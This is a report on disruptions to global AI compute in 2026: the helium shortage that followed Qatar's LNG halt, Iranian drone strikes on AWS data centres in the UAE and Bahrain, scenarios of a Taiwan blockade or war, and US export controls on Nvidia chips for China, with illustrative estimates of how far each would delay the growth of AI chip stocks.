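Even without Qatar, the world produced at least three and a half times as much helium as chipmakers needed. But production was 49 million cubic metres below total demand, so suppliers drew on underground reserves and rationed their customers.

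Chipmakers were in a strong position to get the helium they needed. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* reports that suppliers serve chipmakers and medical imaging centres first when helium is short. Chipmakers could also afford higher prices. The price of helium for immediate delivery had doubled by 21 March and tripled by October, but such sales normally make up only about 2% of the market, and most buyers have long-term contracts.

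Chipmakers would pay almost any plausible price for helium rather than let a fab stand idle. In past shortages the price of helium rose above $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, according to an analyst in Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. At that price, a year's helium for the entire chip industry would cost between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion. Nvidia alone took in $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July.

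Smaller users had a harder time. A laboratory at the University of Chicago needs liquid helium for the magnets in machines used to develop cancer drugs and Alzheimer's treatments. Its supplier offered half of what the laboratory had used the year before. The laboratory found a second supplier, which then warned that it was about to run out, and the staff had to consider which machine to sacrifice. Polar had three suppliers, and only one rationed its deliveries. It kept running and still planned to double its production.

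### Where the replacement helium came from

By mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). American helium exports rose by 70% after the war began. Gas suppliers had also made some preparations. The Japanese company Iwatani held stocks in Japan and the United States (Gas Processing News, *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*, 2026), and the French company Air Liquide opened a plant in Taiwan on 27 March to draw on more sources.

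Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China blocked its helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the Chinese ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long shortage. The ban probably removed little of the helium that fabs use, because China can make only about 1.2 million cubic metres of the purest grade a year. But the two countries' measures left Asian chipmakers more dependent on US helium, which Wang warned about at the end of July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

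The US government completed the sale of its helium system to a private company in 2024, so it had no reserve to release. In October it added helium to its list of critical materials, as St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. Producers can now get more federal financing, but helium from new wells takes years to reach the market.

### Whether AI chip production fell

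The available evidence suggests that fabs kept running. In March, SK hynix said it had enough helium and several suppliers, and TSMC expected no notable effect. Both companies had reason to reassure their customers. Polar's experience seven months into the shortage is better evidence, although Polar does not make leading-edge AI chips. Fabs could still have reduced output slightly without announcing it, for example by making fewer of their less profitable chips. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics expected chipmakers to favour AI chips if they had to choose.

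Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 26 July was 106% higher than a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of AI chips, but revenue is an imperfect measure of how many chips the fabs made. It also rises if Nvidia charges more for each chip, sells more expensive models or includes more networking equipment, and a shortage would push prices up. Revenue also lags behind production, because a chip spends months in fabrication, packaging and assembly before Nvidia sells it. Many of the chips sold that quarter therefore entered a fab before helium stocks could have run low, so revenue in the following two quarters is a better test of whether the loss of helium reduced production.

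Prices don't distort Epoch AI's count of computing power. Its latest figure for annual growth in the stock of AI chips is somewhat lower than its figure for 2025. The loss of helium could have contributed to the difference, but so could shortages of memory or electricity.

A hidden cut in AI chip output would have to be large to matter much. If the lack of helium had reduced output by 10% for six months, the world's stock of AI chips, which normally grows 2.6-fold a year, would have been about two weeks behind its usual growth at the end of that time.

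### The neon shortage of 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had already caused a shortage of helium and of neon, which fabs use in lithography. South Korea responded by looking for more suppliers and for ways to produce such gases at home. Neon is easier to produce domestically because industrial plants can extract it from air. Air contains too little helium to be a worthwhile source, so most countries have to import helium from those with suitable gas fields.

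The experience of 2022 did not make chipmakers less dependent on Qatar. Taiwan got 46% of its rare-gas imports from there in 2021 and nearly 88% in 2025. Buyers who wanted to avoid Russia and Ukraine may have had few other suppliers to choose from. They replaced one risky source with another, and in 2026 they switched to a third country without diversifying much.

### What could have made the shortage worse

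Chipmakers could absorb the loss of helium mainly because they use a small part of the world's supply and can outbid almost everyone else. Neither advantage would help with a material that only chipmakers buy, since they would be bidding against each other. The resin factory that exploded in Japan in 1993 made such a material, and chipmakers relied on stocks and other suppliers' spare capacity.

An American export ban would also have changed the outcome, because a fab whose two approved sources were both closed could not have solved its shortage by paying more. Russia and China both put domestic users first, and the United States could have done the same. It had a strong reason not to, since American AI companies depend on chips made by TSMC. A government without that dependence might have banned exports.

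It is still unclear how long the shortage will last. Qatar's gas exports have begun to recover, and helium production should recover with them. Ras Laffan loaded more than 2.7 million tonnes of liquefied gas in October, up from very little in the summer but less than half of February's 6.2 million, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*. QatarEnergy has extended its force majeure notices into early December. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that the company expects a new liquefaction unit to start production in the first half of 2027, while the two damaged units stay out of action for years.

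Kornbluth expected the shortage to end almost as soon as the strait opened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). If the strait stays closed, suppliers will eventually exhaust the underground reserves that have covered part of the shortfall. Laboratories and other small buyers would probably lose their helium first. Chipmakers would lose theirs only if American deliveries also fell or chipmakers' needs grew much faster than supply.

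## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf

At the beginning of March 2026, during the war that cut off Qatar's helium, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone came down near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Stack, a technology news site, described the strikes as apparently the first military attack on a large cloud company's data centres. Banks, apps and other businesses that relied on AWS there for computing power and storage lost service. Amazon at first expected to reconnect customers within hours, but six months later AWS was still mostly offline in both countries, and some customer data was permanently lost.

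### Six months of repairs

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three zones, so the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services failed because they depended on the damaged zones, according to an AWS notice in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*.

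404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 services had failed on the second day. A service is a product such as rented servers, file storage or a database, and one business may use many. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported that its app and online platform had stopped working. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, contrasted this disruption, which stayed within the region, with earlier software faults at AWS that had caused outages around the world.

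Amazon's forecasts grew longer as the damage became clearer and the attacks continued.

| Date in 2026 | What was offline or impaired | Amazon's forecast for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE zone | Several hours |
| 2 March | Two UAE zones and one in Bahrain | At least a day |
| 30 April | Two UAE zones and the whole Bahrain region | Several more months |
| 15 September | Most services in both regions | No date; more news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027 |

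New attacks set back the repairs in Bahrain. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again on 24 March, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole region offline. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The region had already been offline for about three months by then.

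The known damage in the UAE dates from March, but repairs there were also unfinished in September. Fire, water and structural damage take longer to repair than a power cut, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to deliver. Amazon may also have seen little reason to hurry, because most customers had moved elsewhere and any new machines would have been at risk while the war continued.

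*The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* article published by Hindustan Times, reported that more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain in September. Amazon had restored five in each place. On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Work continued on the other two UAE zones.

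The situation had not visibly improved by the end of October, when The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that Amazon had struggled to repair the sites. In mid-November Iran attacked American military targets in Bahrain three times in five days, ending a lull of about two months, according to WXXI News' *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain* (2026). Amazon does not plan another update on Bahrain before early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least ten months.

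### Why the separate zones did not keep services running

The zones of an AWS region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough to exchange data almost instantly but far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one should not affect another. A program running in two zones can therefore lose one without its users noticing, if the remaining zones have room for the extra work.

AWS's main file-storage service keeps copies of each file across at least three zones so that it can survive the loss of one. webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026) reports that storage worked normally after the first UAE zone lost power on 1 March, and that errors multiplied only when the second zone failed.

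This design assumes that two zones will rarely fail together. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given month, and that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. The chance that at least two fail in the same month is then

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

or about once in 280 years. If a war raised each zone's monthly chance of failure to 30%, the chance of losing at least two would be about 22%. The percentages are invented, but they show how a design that is very safe against accidents can offer little protection in a war. The true wartime risk would probably be higher still, because a country's data centres all face the same enemy at the same time. In Bahrain the damage went beyond what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*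 (2026).

A backup in a distant region would have survived. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers are responsible for making their own remote backups. These cost extra, and the law may forbid them. The UAE generally has strict rules on where domestic companies keep their data, to preserve national control over it. In this war the rules also kept data within reach of the fighting, and the government let some organisations move theirs abroad.

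An Oracle executive told The National that customers in the region now ask about a "digital embassy", an arrangement that lets a country's data move abroad but remain under that country's authority. Banks and some other organisations would need their regulators to approve it.

Customers who could move their systems recovered far sooner than the damaged sites, which faced an outage of more than six months. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. AWS said that most customers had re-established their operations elsewhere, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Customers whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain lost it permanently.

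### What Iran said it was trying to do

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). In late March it published a list of 18 companies it might also attack, including American technology firms and the Emirati AI company G42. It accused Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia of contributing to the attacks on Iran. In April it claimed to have hit a data centre in Dubai linked to Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

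Some of Iran's later threats concerned AI more directly. In a video in April, Iran's military named Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI and data companies that helped Iran's enemies. If governments and investors heeded the warning, fewer AI data centres would open in the Gulf.

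Even so, Ghalibaf's stated complaint was about the companies' part in the war, not the pace or dangers of AI. No public evidence shows that Iran meant to slow AI development, so the strikes differ from the sabotage between rival AI powers that some theories describe. General cloud sites would also have been odd targets for that purpose, since the most capable AI models come mainly from developers whose computing is in the United States.

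### Whether the strikes slowed construction in the Gulf

Before the war, the UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, led by G42. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in September, said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground sites, some of them inside mountains, as well as air defences, stronger concrete, and more backup power and cooling. G42 said that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision, or what the changes would cost.

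The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site costing about $30 billion. Construction has continued, and G42's data-centre division expected to finish the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). This contradicts *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, in which the Iranian news agency ABNA reported that the whole project had stopped.

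OpenAI is a less certain tenant. American and Emirati officials announced in May 2025 that it would be the first to use the campus and would eventually take a fifth of its capacity, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease. The war may have prolonged the delay, but nine months had already passed without a signature when the fighting began. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress in the UAE. It has evidently not given up on the country, since in early November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

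Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects across the Gulf has generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs and some late deliveries. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in the region's technology by 2030. Oracle said it had added "a couple" of data centres in six months and would open more, though it was reluctant to reveal all their locations.

These examples may make the effect on investment look smaller than it is, because companies find it hard to abandon projects they have started or promised. The strikes are more likely to affect unannounced decisions. Tahir Gok, a consultant on Middle Eastern data centres, told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had become more cautious about further investment in the region. He also warned against treating the war as the main influence on the industry, since the Gulf has yet to show it can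 attract enough customers for all the planned sites.

In July the US government let G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy advanced AI chips without an export licence until April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). This gave companies a new reason to build in the UAE while the war was discouraging them, so the two effects cannot be separated using investment figures alone.

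Protection will also make Gulf sites more expensive. At an industry conference in November, the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, called data centres critical national infrastructure and said that operators must plan their security from the start of the design (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). Spreading chips across more sites reduces the damage from any one strike but raises costs every year, even without further strikes. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that every additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and that large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

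If higher costs drive companies out of the Gulf, much of the investment will probably go elsewhere. Two Egyptian firms have already committed $400 million to data centres, hoping to win business from the region. Relocating could delay particular projects, especially where electricity is harder to obtain than in the UAE, but most of the planned computing capacity would still be built.

### A long outage but a small loss

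After the strikes, Amazon raised its planned investment for 2026 to about $220 billion, or roughly $600 million a day, most of it for new infrastructure. If replacing everything it lost in the Gulf cost $5 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would equal about eight days of planned spending. AWS took in a record $42.2 billion from April to June, when both Gulf regions were largely out of service. Amazon also announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana, its third in that state, in the weeks before it said that data had been permanently lost.

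The loss of AI computing was small too. Suppose, generously, that the damaged sites had used 100 megawatts, all of it for AI. With AI using around 30 gigawatts worldwide, the 198 days from 1 March to 15 September would have cost the world

198 days × 0.1 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.66 days,

or about 16 hours of its AI computing. That is nearly fifty times the equivalent estimate for Berlin's January blackout, because the outage lasted so much longer, but it is still less than a day. The true figure was probably much lower, since these sites mainly provided ordinary cloud services.

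### Why an AI training site would be harder to replace

The damaged sites served many customers who each needed a modest amount of computing, which AWS could supply from other regions. A developer training a leading model may need most of a very large site for months. The *Wall Street Journal*'s report puts the cost of AI data centres at at least $50 billion per gigawatt, mainly because of the chips. A bank can afford to keep a second copy of its systems running in another country, but hardly any AI developer could afford to keep a spare gigawatt site idle.

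Losing data would be less of a problem for an AI developer. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can store them on another continent, so a strike would not necessarily destroy months of work. A training run can also pause, whereas a bank's customers need their accounts every day. Finding enough chips to resume would be harder. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity already is.

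If a war destroyed a one-gigawatt AI site, the world would lose about a thirtieth of its AI computing. At recent growth rates, that would set the world's stock of chips back by just under two weeks. The developer using the site could lose a much larger share of its own capacity. Replacing the site could take nearly two years, and until then the developer would have to rent chips from others or train smaller models. It would lose less if it had already spread its training across several linked sites.

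## What a war over Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips

A war over Taiwan would probably disrupt chip production more than data centres, whereas the war with Iran damaged a few data centres and left chip production almost untouched. TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims as its territory. A blockade or an invasion could stop most of the supply of new AI chips while data centres elsewhere kept running. The interruption might last a few months or many years, depending mainly on whether the fabs survived.

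Bloomberg Economics (2026), the research arm of the news company, considers a total blockade or an invasion unlikely for now but thinks the risk is growing. Its most likely scenario is a further rise in tension short of a major crisis, costing the world economy about 0.2% of a year's output. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, reports that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 10% or more.

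### Taiwan's share of production

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production depend on which chips count as advanced. TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026), and DW gives the same figure for the most advanced chips used in AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that in 2024 Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips, which process data rather than store it. This figure is probably lower because it covers a broader category that includes Intel's and Samsung's fabs, which make few AI chips. The higher figure is the better guide to Taiwan's share of AI chips, after subtracting what TSMC makes abroad.

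TSMC's production outside Taiwan is small but growing. In July 2026 its first fab in Arizona was still increasing output, and its chips were at least a generation behind the newest made in Taiwan. TSMC planned to move machines into a second Arizona fab at the end of 2026 and a third in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The company's finance director said that the first fab now works as efficiently as those in Taiwan, but that the newest processes will still start in Taiwan, as DonanımHaber's *TSMC, ABD’deki 165 milyar dolarlık yatırımını büyütecek* reports. TSMC's working plant in Japan makes older kinds of chips.

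The Arizona fab's customers still depend on Taiwan, because an AI processor cannot be used until a packaging plant has joined it to its memory. Nvidia's first American-made AI processors had to go to Taiwan for this step, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) considers packaging and testing as critical for AI chips as fabrication. TSMC's plans for Arizona could eventually include ten fabs and two packaging plants, costing $265 billion, but TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* notes that the company has set no timetable for the latest additions.

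Taiwan's share will fall slowly, because TSMC is also expanding at home. It was building 25 fabs and packaging plants in 2026, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). American customers long resisted moving their orders to the United States because chips made there cost over 25% more, which would have put them at a disadvantage against rivals that did not pay extra. Mickle reports a forecast that the United States will make about 10% of the world's chips of all kinds in 2030, about the same as in 2020.

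### A blockade

China could try to force Taiwan to submit with a blockade by sea and air. This would block exports of finished chips and imports of the fuel and materials that fabs need. Taiwan imports most of its energy, so how long its fabs could keep working would depend on its fuel stocks and on how many ships got through.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran 26 war games of a blockade of Taiwan, each covering up to 20 weeks. It also calculated that if nothing got through, Taiwan's electricity production would fall to 20% of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services (CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025). All manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level (Defense News, 2025). If Taiwan had built up its reserves and prepared its economy beforehand, electricity production would still be at about 80% in the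 eighth week.

The games' outcomes varied widely. In one, American and Taiwanese forces escorted supply ships to the island. Electricity production fell to 35% of normal but recovered fully before the 20 weeks ended. However, the two countries lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and thousands of people on both sides were killed or wounded. In a much worse game, Taiwan could meet only 24% of its demand for electricity, too little for even minimal health and safety services.

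The games measured electricity, and chip output might not have fallen by the same proportion. If Taiwan had half its usual power, for instance, the government could keep the fabs running by cutting off other users. According to Fox News, Singleton and Montgomery think a blockade could halve electricity generation within weeks and force leaders to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers. Even fabs with enough power would eventually run out of imported materials such as helium.

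Bloomberg Economics assumes a one-year blockade in its economic estimates, mainly to make its scenarios comparable. It expects that China would actually lift the blockade, or other countries would break it, much sooner. Manufacturers would use up their chip stocks within weeks. After the blockade ended, fabs that had stood idle could need months to resume exports.

A long blockade might also turn into a war. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that any blockade creates pressure to escalate that is hard to contain. In the five games where players could choose how far to escalate, most were reluctant to do so, but the two navies still fired on each other in all five.

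### A war that leaves the fabs standing

An invasion would probably stop chip production even if no weapon hit a fab, because the fabs would lose power, supplies and staff. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war between the United States and China over Taiwan might last a few months, but it calculates the losses for a full year, at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output. It assumes that American trade with China stops completely, that neither country attacks the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons.

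The figure also depends on how well manufacturers can manage without Taiwanese chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries that use chips cut production in proportion to the shortage, so a factory with 60% fewer chips makes 60% fewer phones. If a shortage of some chips stopped those industries, the loss would exceed 15% of world output. Stockpiles and substitutes could reduce the loss, but Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that chips are much harder to stockpile or replace than oil, because a company that changes supplier may have to alter its software and get new certification.

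The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its Vision of Humanity website, puts the cost of a war at $10 trillion and the cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion. Mickle describes a confidential report that the consultancy McKinsey wrote for American chip companies in 2022. It found that many large technology firms had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down.

| Source and scenario | World output | Taiwan | China | United States |
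|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of Humanity: blockade | −2.8% | Almost −40% | −7% | – |
| Bloomberg Economics: blockade for a year | −5.3% | −12.5% | −8.9% | −3.2% |
| McKinsey, in Mickle: loss of Taiwan's chips | – | – | −16% | −11% |
| Bloomberg Economics: war for a year | −9.6% | −40% | −11% | −6.6% |

One of the two blockade estimates is about twice as high as the other for the world but only a third as high for Taiwan, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, all the estimates imply a severe recession, and the higher ones imply one worse than the 2008 financial crisis.

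There is less evidence on how soon undamaged fabs would work again after a war. TSMC restored its fabs within three days of the 2024 earthquake, but it had its staff, suppliers and electricity throughout. After a war, engineers might have fled or died, and foreign companies might refuse to maintain the machines, especially if China controlled the island. Bloomberg Economics suggests that if China took over Taiwan's chip industry, the United States might extend its export controls to Taiwan. Undamaged fabs could therefore go years without supplying AI developers.

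### The loss of the fabs themselves

If the fighting destroyed the fabs, the world would have to build new ones, almost certainly outside Taiwan. A fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020, and the first fab there was still raising its output six years later, even though the company could send experienced engineers from Taiwan.

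Money would probably be a smaller obstacle than time. A fab for the newest processes costs $25 billion to $35 billion, so ten would cost $250 billion to $350 billion. That is about four to five and a half times the most that TSMC expects to invest in 2026, but the largest technology companies could afford it between them. But they could not buy the lithography machines immediately, because every new fab would need them from ASML at the same time.

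*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives two very different estimates of the recovery time: either other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months, or world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months may be enough for a rival to match TSMC's technology, but not to build the fabs needed to match its output. Fifteen years seems too long now that TSMC has a working leading-edge fab in Arizona and others under construction. Four to ten years is more plausible, with the upper end most likely if TSMC lost many of its experienced engineers in the war.

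### Whether to deny the fabs to China

Strategists disagree about whether the United States or Taiwan should make sure that China could never use captured fabs. Supporters argue that announcing such a policy in advance would remove one reason to invade. They also fear that China could gain control of an industry on which American AI companies and much of the rest of the world economy depend.

Opponents doubt the threat would deter China. Every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification with Taiwan a central goal, as Bloomberg Economics notes, so China might invade even if it expected to gain no fabs. The threat could also harm relations with the Taiwanese, whose economy depends on the chip industry. Many in Taiwan hope that the world's need for their chips will discourage an attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that closer cooperation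 on AI chips between American and Taiwanese companies could strengthen this shield.

China might gain little from capturing the fabs. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that China would struggle to get TSMC's employees to cooperate or to recreate their skills. It would also need spare parts and maintenance from foreign companies whose governments had just opposed the invasion. If that is right, destroying the fabs would deny China very little, and everyone else would lose years of production.

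Disabling the fabs temporarily would avoid some of that loss, since their owners could restart them after a favourable peace. But China might eventually run them, or use them to bargain for access to chips and chipmaking tools. The choice between the two policies therefore depends on how likely Taiwan is to regain control, which nobody can know before a war.

AI could also give China a reason to destroy the fabs. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that if the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to eliminate TSMC. The aim would be to slow American AI development. But an attack would also deprive China of Taiwanese chips and risk a war with the United States, so China would have to consider American AI an extraordinary threat to attempt it.

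### How far AI would fall behind

No detailed published model seems to estimate how long a war over Taiwan would delay AI. The LessWrong post criticizes AI forecasts for usually leaving out such a war or assuming that AI would cause it, and calls for experts to model it. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* contains a short amateur program that compares a leading American project with a Chinese one. It assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and that American companies pool their chips right after an invasion. In one case, where China also steals an American model, the American lead shrinks to three months. The program is too simple to give useful dates, and it measures the gap between the two countries, not the overall delay to AI.

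The effect on the stock of chips is easier to estimate. Suppose the stock normally grows 2.6-fold a year and a tenth of AI chip production continues, mostly in China and Arizona. In the table, the lower figure in each range applies if this surviving production keeps growing at the old rate, and the higher figure applies if it does not grow. The durations are illustrative.

| Scenario | Time without Taiwanese chips | How far behind the stock is at the end |
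|---|---|---|
| Short blockade, then a restart | 6 months | About 5 months |
| War that leaves the fabs standing | 18 months | 15 to 16 months |
| Destruction of the fabs | 4 years | 27 to 44 months |

If chipmakers kept adding capacity, the delay caused by a short blockade would shrink to about one month by two years after the blockade began. Such a recovery is unlikely if the fabs were destroyed, because new fabs would first have to match the output of the old ones, and by then output would otherwise have grown many times over.

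The leading developers could keep expanding for a while by taking chips from other users. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute needs each quadrupled every year and no new chips arrived, the two companies, starting from their share at the end of 2025, would be using every AI chip in the world within 14 to 16 months. They could therefore keep expanding through a short blockade if they could afford the chips, but not for long enough to outlast the loss of TSMC's fabs.

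It is uncertain whether AI developers could afford chips during a war. Chips already in data centres would become more valuable, and their owners could charge more to rent them out. But AI developers depend on investors, and Bloomberg Economics warns that a war could cause a market crash and a slump in investment, because American markets rely heavily on optimism about AI. Governments might also claim chips for military use. Military research might speed AI up by more than the loss of chips slowed it down, a possibility raised in *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a question on a play-money forecasting site. One trader there thought a war would be too short for that.

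The retirement of old chips would also matter more in a long interruption. AI chips typically remain in service for only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Owners would keep them longer if they could not buy better ones, but some would still fail each year. After four years with few deliveries, the world could have less AI compute than when the war began.

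### Who would lose most

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion would damage AI development in the West much more than in China, because Western companies get their best chips from Taiwan while China is building its own supply. The LessWrong post presents this as less certain, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and try harder to prevent smuggling.

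Whether China would overtake the United States in AI compute probably depends on how long a war interrupted Taiwan's chip production. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If it added none, China would catch up in a little over three years by doubling its annual production of AI chips every year from the 2025 level, or in more than 15 years if production stayed at that level. A blockade of a few months would leave the United States well ahead, but China could overtake it if Taiwan's fabs were gone for years and China's own chip industry escaped serious damage. Production in Arizona and at Intel would delay that.

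Most of the harm would have nothing to do with AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that South Korea's economy would shrink by 23% in the first year of a war and Japan's by almost 15%. Worldwide smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80%. Taiwan would suffer the heaviest losses, from the fighting and from shortages of electricity and imported goods. Anyone who welcomed the war as a way to slow AI would have to weigh these harms against a delay of uncertain length.

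Only a state could cause a disruption on this scale. If a small group damaged one fab, TSMC's others would keep running. A blockade stops all the fabs at once, but only for as long as a navy and an air force can maintain it. In the CSIS wargame with escorted supply ships, China lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships in 20 weeks, and Taiwan had its electricity back by the end.

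## American controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China

Since October 2022 the United States has used export law to limit China's supply of advanced chips, the longest deliberate restriction on AI chips so far. The rules, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limit both the AI chips that Chinese customers can buy and the machines that Chinese fabs would need to make such chips themselves. Both limits appear in BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024). Four years after the controls began, China has perhaps a tenth as much AI compute as the United States, yet its best models seem to trail American ones by months rather than years.

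### Changing rules on AI chips

The first rule required a licence to sell chips to China if they combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that stayed below the thresholds. In October 2023 BIS dropped the threshold for connection speed and added one for performance density, roughly a chip's computing speed relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

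Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slower still. An H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The H20 still sold well because it outperformed most processors Chinese firms could make in quantity and ran Nvidia's software, which their engineers preferred.

In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement that stopped sales of the H20, and in July it let them resume. John Moolenaar, a Republican who heads a House panel on China, objected that officials were comparing the H20 with the best American chips, when they should have compared it with the best chip that China could mass-produce. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20, so lifting the American ban did not restore the supply.

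In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to judge applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, and they could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Each chip also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, and the government collected a 25% tariff on it there.

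By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them more than 3.4 million, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far.

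Deliveries then increased. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be fewer than 100,000 chips at about $25,000 each, a typical price for an H100 in American smuggling cases. About 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason. A Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had by then largely refused to accept them. For much of 2026, China's import policy therefore restricted H200 deliveries more than American law did.

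### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

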